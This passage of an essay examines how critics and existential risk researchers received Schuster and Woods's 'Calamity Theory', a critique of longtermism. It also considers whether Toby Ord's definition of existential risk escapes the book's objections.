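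The claim to originality on animals needs some qualification. Torres also mentions Bostrom's low ranking of biodiversity loss, but only to explain why longtermists play down climate change. Crary calls the longtermist treatment of animals "particularly objectionable" but leaves the details to another publication. Schuster and Woods treat the loss of other species as part of their subject. They also offer a positive view, the "ecological existentialism" of Deborah Bird Rose, an anthropologist who worked on reconciliation between Indigenous people and settlers in Australia. Rose describes a "kinship of becoming" among species, with no fixed goal and nothing guaranteed to rescue them.

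Every critic here quotes Bostrom, usually to show what his claims imply. Schuster and Woods, who are literary scholars, focus on his wording. They examine how he uses the word "existential", and they find the Future of Humanity Institute's name ironic, since on their reading the future it had in mind was "not to be human anymore". This method makes it hard to accuse them of inventing an opponent, but it reveals little about money or institutions. Crary faults another critic, the philosopher Kieran Setiya, for treating longtermism as "a mere set of ideas". She could say much the same of *Calamity Theory*, although its third chapter does compare the dream of ever-expanding superintelligence to the endless growth of capital.

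As a remedy, Torres has called for people "to slow down or completely halt further technological innovation", and Brennan answers that for most of history only half of all children lived to 15, against 96 per cent today. Schuster and Woods do not object to useful technology, so that reply does not apply to them. Brennan's other complaint, that Torres barely describes the humbler society meant to replace the present one, also applies to the planetary democracy that Schuster and Woods want.

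### Do the other critics cite the book?

Crary does not cite Schuster and Woods in her 39 notes. She does cite Torres's Aeon essay, which she credits for stressing how extreme the means justified by longtermist reasoning could be, and she thanks Torres for correspondence.

Fritz doesn't mention *Calamity Theory* either, in an essay whose 100 notes cite Torres, an earlier essay by Crary, Cremer and Kemp, and Moynihan. This omission is the more surprising of the two, because Fritz discusses so many of the same subjects. The essay criticises transhumanists for dismissing the body, quotes Bostrom's "Letter from Utopia", from which *Calamity Theory* takes the title of its conclusion, and even refers to lectures by Brassier. The most likely explanation is that Fritz had not come across the book, since it would clearly have supported the essay's argument.

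Other writers have tended to start from Torres's work. The Conversation's *Climate crisis and the dangers of tech-obsessed long-termism* builds on Torres's Aeon essay. *Extinction of the human species*, a scientific review of its possible causes, refers readers to Moynihan, Torres and Ware for the history, philosophy and politics of the idea.

It is unclear whether two larger books cite *Calamity Theory*. One is Torres's *Human Extinction* (2023), which runs to more than 500 pages and traces the idea of human extinction from the Presocratic philosophers to existential risk studies. *Calamity Theory* falls within its scope, but Routledge's description and chapter list don't show whether it is among the references. The other is Adam Becker's *More Everything Forever* (2025), which one reader on the Effective Altruism Forum summed up as a highly critical account of TESCREAL.

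## Did existential risk researchers respond to the book?

No existential risk researcher seems to have replied to *Calamity Theory* at length, but Cremer and Kemp cited it in *Democratising Risk*, which they dated 28 December 2021, ten weeks after the book came out. Cremer then worked at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford and Kemp at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, so the book quickly reached two of the field's main research centres.

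Existential risk researchers made little use of the book. Cremer and Kemp cite it once, alongside a column from *Der Spiegel*, to support the remark that techno-utopian ideas "closely echo popular Silicon Valley ideology". When they republished the paper as a book chapter in September 2024, this was still the only citation of the book in 190 notes. They don't discuss any of the book's three critiques. The point they cite it for did matter to Woods, who told The Good Robot that he was drawn to the subject partly for what it could teach about "the ideology of Silicon Valley".

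A different note in the 2024 chapter comes closer to an answer, although it doesn't mention Schuster and Woods, who had complained that nobody in the field discusses what "existential" means. Cremer and Kemp use the term "existential ethics" for the question of which forms of society are good or bad, and they add that other writers already use it in connection with existentialism. They say they are aware of the overlap but find the word hard to give up because the field relies on it so heavily. At least two researchers had therefore noticed the shared word, but they give it one footnote and treat it as an inconvenience, which is roughly how the book's reviewer in social epistemology saw it.

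### Where the book does not appear

Schuster and Woods do not appear in any of the 142 notes to *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life* (Beard and Torres, 2024), a history of existential risk research. We can infer little from the omission, because the history stops at 2020 and a version of the account was already online that year. The only later scholarship in the notes is Torres's own 2021 Aeon essay and 2023 book, *Human Extinction*.

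The two works still have much in common. Beard and Torres trace the idea of human extinction through Byron's poem "Darkness", Mary Shelley's *The Last Man* and the essays of H. G. Wells, all of which literary scholars know well. They write that marginalised peoples may find it "callous" when scholars from the traditions of European imperialism present themselves as saviours of the human race. Schuster used the same word about Bostrom's method. They also hope that a more diverse field would learn from African, Asian and Indigenous futurisms, much as Schuster recommended Afrofuturism. Nothing suggests that either pair influenced the other, but some researchers in the field had come to share several of the book's complaints.

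The Effective Altruism Forum, where longtermists do much of their arguing, has a page called *Criticism of longtermism and existential risk studies*. A saved copy lists nineteen recently tagged posts, none of them about the book. Many concern numbers, such as whether other users have exaggerated the chance that nuclear war would end humanity. One is a talk called "Longtermism, the 'Spirit' of Digital Capitalism", so the forum's users don't exclude social theory. The list covers only a year or two of tagging and could easily miss a discussion from the months after publication. A web search for the book's title and the forum's name finds no post either, but it could miss a remark deep in a comment thread.

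Searches for the book's title have found no reply from Bostrom or Ord. A substantial published reply is therefore unlikely, but either of them might have answered briefly in a lecture, an interview or a footnote that such searches would miss.

### The conversation on The Good Robot

Schuster and Woods's interview on The Good Robot is the closest they came to an exchange with the field, though not a very close one. Kerry Mackereth, one of the hosts, counted herself among people "adjacent to this field", but neither she nor her co-host, Eleanor Drage, defended Bostrom. The podcast's website gives no date for the conversation, only a date of February 2025 for the page's last update. The transcript swaps Schuster's and Woods's names during the introductions, but the later labels match the names the hosts use when asking questions.

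Woods came closest to defending existential risk researchers when he distinguished their newer policy work from the early model that the book attacks. Beard and Torres support this distinction. They divide the field's history into a transhumanist wave that began in the early 2000s, a longtermist wave that grew with effective altruism after 2009, and a more recent wave that concentrates on global systems and takes less interest in ethics.

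Hin-Yan Liu, Kristian Cedervall Lauta and Matthijs Maas, three scholars of disaster law and policy in Copenhagen, work in this third way. They distinguish a hazard from a society's vulnerability and exposure to it. For instance, a volcanic eruption is a hazard, and a food system that would fail without sunlight is a vulnerability. On this view, a small shock can destroy a fragile enough society. Schuster's remark about capitalism and economic insecurity makes a similar point.

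Woods may have conceded too much, though. Cremer and Kemp counted citations in May 2021 and found 1,046 for Bostrom's papers of 2002 and 2013 together, against 24 for the paper by Liu and colleagues, which had been out for only three years. They admit that the comparison is imperfect, but point out that alternative frameworks like that of Liu and colleagues don't offer a new definition of existential risk, so Bostrom's definitions and close variants remain the most popular. If that is right, the work Schuster and Woods criticized was old but still in use.

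The division of the field may also help explain the lack of a reply. Third-wave researchers already reject much of what the book attacks, so they have little reason to defend it. The longtermists had more reason to reply, but they had other critics to deal with.

### The replies that other critics drew

Longtermists had begun answering Torres before *Calamity Theory* was published. Belfield's *Response to Torres' 'The Case Against Longtermism'*, which was circulating by March 2021, went through Torres's minibook point by point. Belfield, who had come across the minibook in a syllabus, called it insightful as well as polemical and conceded that "many of the criticisms of Bostrom strike true".

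The comments below Belfield's post were much angrier. Torres had argued that longtermism supports a form of white supremacy, and several longtermists took this as a personal accusation. A co-director of the Cambridge centre, where Torres had once visited for a couple of months, wrote that Torres was using the term in its critical race theory sense, but that most readers would understand something far worse. The co-director thought this way of arguing "salts the earth" for anyone who wants a discussion. Torres accused the co-director of lying in the same comments. Yet the co-director also agreed that the field had started among elites in rich countries, that people from other backgrounds might challenge its assumptions most effectively, and that it should look beyond utilitarianism. Schuster and Woods would have welcomed these concessions, although the dispute was about a different book.

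Much of the dispute over *Democratising Risk*, by contrast, took place before publication. Cremer described it on the Effective Altruism Forum when the paper appeared. The published text was version 28. More than twenty people had reviewed the paper, and she and Kemp had chosen about half of them because they expected them to be sceptical. Cremer wrote that they lost "sleep, time, friends, collaborators, and mentors", and that some senior scholars tried to stop the paper because they feared it would offend the field's funders. She said she didn't know whether that fear was justified.

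Funders replied in the thread. William MacAskill wrote that he was sorry and offered to help pay for more such criticism. A commenter writing on behalf of Open Philanthropy, the largest of these funders, said that whoever had issued such warnings did not speak for the organization. Other commenters criticized the paper itself. One complained that Cremer and Kemp had tried to cover too much and said nothing about how hard it is to bring future generations into a democratic process.

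These critics got answers, but Schuster and Woods apparently did not. Discipline probably explains the difference better than tone or access. According to Cremer and Kemp, analytic moral philosophers dominate the senior ranks of the field, and a chapter that moves from Kierkegaard to Heidegger is difficult for readers trained to distrust both. An offensive tone can provoke a reply, as it did with Torres, but Cremer and Kemp wrote politely and caused just as much trouble. Access can't be the reason, since the publisher put *Calamity Theory* online for free. Still, discipline is hard to separate from venue, because Torres reached a wide audience with ordinary philosophical prose in magazines.

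The best explanation for why Torres, Cremer and Kemp drew responses is that they were insiders or had been. Their colleagues knew them, shared projects with them and worried that they might damage the field's reputation and funding. Cremer asked for specific changes, such as breaking up the big funding bodies, and the people who ran those bodies could hardly ignore her. Schuster and Woods called for planetary democracy, which was outside any grant-maker's control. Three cases are too few to be sure, but the critics' standing in the field fits the response in all three, unlike their tone.

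Researchers who did not respond publicly to *Calamity Theory* were not necessarily indifferent to it. Cremer reported that several effective altruists privately thanked her and said they had reached similar conclusions, but asked her not to attach their names to those conclusions. Researchers who agreed with *Calamity Theory* might have been similarly reluctant to say so publicly.

### Does Ord's definition escape the criticism?

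Belfield's post is about Torres, but it contains the best reply available to a defender of the field. He argues that Bostrom's unusual commitments belong to an early version of longtermism. Toby Ord restated the case in *The Precipice*, which defines an existential risk as one that "threatens the destruction of humanity's long-term potential". Ord leaves open what that potential is. He wants humanity first to reach "existential security", a state in which the risks are low, and then to hold a "Long Reflection", a patient collective discussion of what to do with its future. On Belfield's reading, people could conclude that discussion by deciding never to become posthuman or leave Earth, and longtermists need not count that as a catastrophe.

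Much of this answers the book's first critique. Ord's definition concerns humanity rather than "Earth-originating intelligent life", so intelligence is no longer what must be saved. Belfield also says that accepting it doesn't require total utilitarianism, since Ord appeals to virtue and to what people owe the past. The argument doesn't need computer-simulated minds either, because trillions of people could live on Earth if humanity lasted only as long as an average mammal species.

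Tiny probabilities become unnecessary as well. Belfield starts from Ord's figure of one in six for this century and thinks good policies, such as arms control, might reduce the risk by between 1 and 10 per cent. Take the lowest figure and read it as a proportion of the risk:

1/6 × 1/100 = 1/600.

If the catastrophe would kill all eight billion people now alive, a cut of that size would save about 13 million of them in expectation. This figure is somewhat too high, because Ord's one in six includes disasters that leave survivors, but even a tenth of it would justify a good deal of effort. The calculation leaves out future people, so a reader who finds Bostrom's 10⁵² lives absurd could still accept it.

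The second critique still applies, because the argument now depends entirely on Ord's one-in-six estimate. Schuster and Woods doubt that anyone can calculate the chance of an event without precedent, and a larger estimate is no better founded than a small one. AI accounts for the largest part of Ord's total. Cremer and Kemp object that his figure for AI relies on a survey of machine learning researchers, which they consider a doubtful guide to whether AI could end humanity. They also quote Ord's own statement that the case for existential risk from AI is "clearly speculative".

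Ord's openness about humanity's potential also causes problems. Cremer and Kemp point out that researchers need to know what that potential is before they can say what threatens it, yet Ord postpones the question until the threats are under control. They allow that this matters little for extinction, which nearly everyone wants to avoid, but it does matter for his other cases. Ord counts a permanent return to life without agriculture as an existential catastrophe, and somebody who values freedom or equality more than technology might not agree. They even see an advantage in Bostrom's version, because he states his transhumanist values openly and a reader can reject them, whereas a researcher who uses an abstract definition may not notice similar values in it.

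Cremer and Kemp cite Ord's warning about "desired dystopias", in which people choose a bad future because an ideology has corrupted their judgement. One of his examples is a world that decides to "completely renounce further technological progress". This doesn't flatly contradict Belfield, because people could refuse to become posthuman and still keep inventing things. But it shows that Ord has ruled out at least one possible verdict of the Long Reflection before it begins.

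Schuster and Woods would not accept that Ord's definition avoids their criticism. Woods said on The Good Robot that the book discusses Ord "quite a bit", and he named Ord and Bostrom as sources of the model under which past genocides do not count as existential. Ord's new definition still excludes a genocide that leaves the rest of humanity's potential intact, and it still leaves out animals. In *The Existential Roots of Existential Risk*, Schuster and Woods say that mitigating existential risk makes sense "only in confronting concrete situations of suffering", such as colonialism and economic oppression. Ord made the definition more abstract so that more people could accept it, which takes it further from the concrete focus that Schuster and Woods want.

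Belfield does agree with them about surveillance. Cremer and Kemp describe how Bostrom imagined everyone wearing a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, so that officials could stop anyone about to use a devastating weapon. Belfield rejects the idea because the main dangers so far have come from armies and large companies, and watching individuals would do little about those.

Belfield's strongest point against Schuster and Woods concerns consent. He says that the living hold unjust power over future generations, who have no vote and cannot retaliate. Schuster and Woods want decisions about existential risk to rest on the agreement of those affected, but most of those people don't exist yet and cannot agree. Their answer would have to come from Jonas, whose rule against permanent decisions protects later people's ability to choose. The Long Reflection is meant to protect the same ability,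 but only until it ends. After that, Ord would let humanity remake itself permanently, which Jonas's rule would forbid. A defender of Ord could reply that a permanent ban on enhancement would also bind later generations. Schuster and Woods could avoid this by letting each generation renew or lift the ban, as long as no generation makes a change its successors could not undo.
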